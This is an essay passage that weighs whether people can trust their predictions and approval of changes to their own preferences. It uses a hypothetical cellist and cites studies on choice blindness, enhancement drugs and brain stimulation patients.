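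The optimism of younger adults may be partly wishful. Urban (2025), in *Why We Believe the Future Will Feel Better*, summarises four experiments in Norway and the United States in which people predicted more happiness and meaning in their future than they recalled in their past. They did so even when they thought about both in the same session. They were also optimistic for their friends but not their enemies, which suggests they were predicting what they thought people deserved. Because the experiments compared predictions with memories, they can't show by themselves which was wrong.

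These results concern feelings and satisfaction, so they bear only indirectly on approval. The cellist could be quite wrong about how happy chess will make her and still be right that she will prefer having had the procedure. She might be miserable for a year but glad throughout that she had it. The results matter more if she accepts the procedure because she expects to be happier, or if contentment is part of what would make the change good, since she may then be overestimating the benefit.

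### Arguing for the opposite view

People who approve of a change can usually give reasons, but an experiment in a Swedish park suggests some caution about trusting their approval more when the reasons are good. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 passers-by to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them.

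By then, glue on the back of the clipboard had pulled a slip of paper off the page and exposed new wording for two of those statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid the monitoring now appeared to have agreed that it should permit it. Hall and colleagues call a failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, counting those they said only afterwards that they had noticed, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one.

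Many participants then defended the reversed opinion. Three judges read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and Hall and colleagues counted a defence only if all three agreed on its direction. By this test, 53 per cent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion. Nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was an extreme 1 or 9, and people who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

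Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, obtained a similar result in New York during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits, and the experimenters secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle. The 69 people who received altered forms corrected 12 per cent of the altered answers they discussed, and 94 per cent gave reasons for the moderate overall score they now seemed to have. In an online version with 498 people, participants corrected 41 per cent.

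It is less clear how far people adopt the new opinions as their own. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which political attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. They also cite two election studies, in which false feedback changed how people intended to vote in Sweden but not in Argentina. In New York, the participants who had just explained their moderation still saw as large a gap in competence between Clinton and Trump as the control group did.

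Some participants may also have noticed more than they admitted. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 64 people pairs of pictures, asked which was more beautiful, and sometimes asked them to explain why they had chosen the one they had rejected. Afterwards the participants learned about the swaps and tried to identify them. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, they identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned at the time. In the second, which used black-and-white faces, they identified only 20 of 68. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they didn't mention, as pupils do when people are surprised.

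Many participants who kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to studies that use conjuring tricks, where people may conclude that they have misremembered. The participants in the park could also object easily by saying they had misread the question, and very few said at the end that they had felt something was wrong but hadn't mentioned it. Some probably still kept a suspicion to themselves.

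Choice blindness affects how much weight approval deserves as evidence. Either the people in the park failed to notice the switch and sincerely defended opinions they had rejected minutes earlier, or they noticed and played along, which would show that people can argue well for opinions they know they don't hold. In both cases, the chess player's skill in explaining why chess is better than music would be weak evidence that it is. We learn much less from the experiment about whether the cellist can predict her approval, since nobody asked the participants what they would think later.

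### Reluctance to change certain traits

The cellist may also want to know how far she can trust her unwillingness to change. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much less willing to take a drug for a trait they considered fundamental to the self, such as being at ease socially, than for a less fundamental one, such as memory. How morally acceptable they found a drug strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

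Advertising could remove this reluctance. When a slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be who they already were, instead of making them more than that, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred the drugs for less fundamental ones.

This study measured present objections, so it doesn't show whether people would have approved after taking the drugs. They may have correctly foreseen that they would feel like strangers to themselves. Or they may have been satisfied with the traits they had, which Quoidbach and colleagues suggest is one reason people don't expect to change. The slogan's effect does show that an objection can disappear without anyone learning anything new about the drug. If the clinic told the cellist that the procedure would release the chess player she had always been, and her doubts faded, she should ask whether she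 had learned anything new about the procedure.

### When doctors can switch the change off

Brain stimulation is unusual because doctors can turn it off and consult the patient in both states. The man who acquired a love of Johnny Cash went back to the Rolling Stones whenever his stimulators ran down. No one had predicted the change, which shows that a treatment can alter preferences nobody thought to ask about. We can't learn from his case which music was better for him, because he liked Cash only while the stimulation was on. His doctors did not have to decide which taste should count, since the stimulation was treating a severe illness and the new taste did no harm.

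Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) faced a much harder decision in the Netherlands. Their patient, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease, could move fairly well when electrodes stimulated a region deep in his brain, but this also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without the stimulation he was clear-headed but severely disabled. Medication did not control the mania, and the doctors found no stimulation setting that gave him both mobility and a clear mind, so he would have to live either in a nursing home with the stimulation off or in a psychiatric hospital with it on.

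The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they judged him competent to decide only in that state. He chose to have it on, and they admitted him to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

They asked when the man could understand the choice and weigh it up, not which state showed his true self or which preferences had come first. They did not treat his satisfaction while manic, which the stimulation may have produced, as a reason to continue. He knew both conditions from experience, so he did not have to rely on other people's accounts of mania.

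His choice is not evidence that mania was good for him, or even that he approved of what he wanted when manic. He may have accepted the mania in order to be able to move. One decision by one patient also can't show how well he could predict his later attitude. The doctors' test would not help the cellist decide between her own preferences and the chess player's, because she and the chess player would both be competent.
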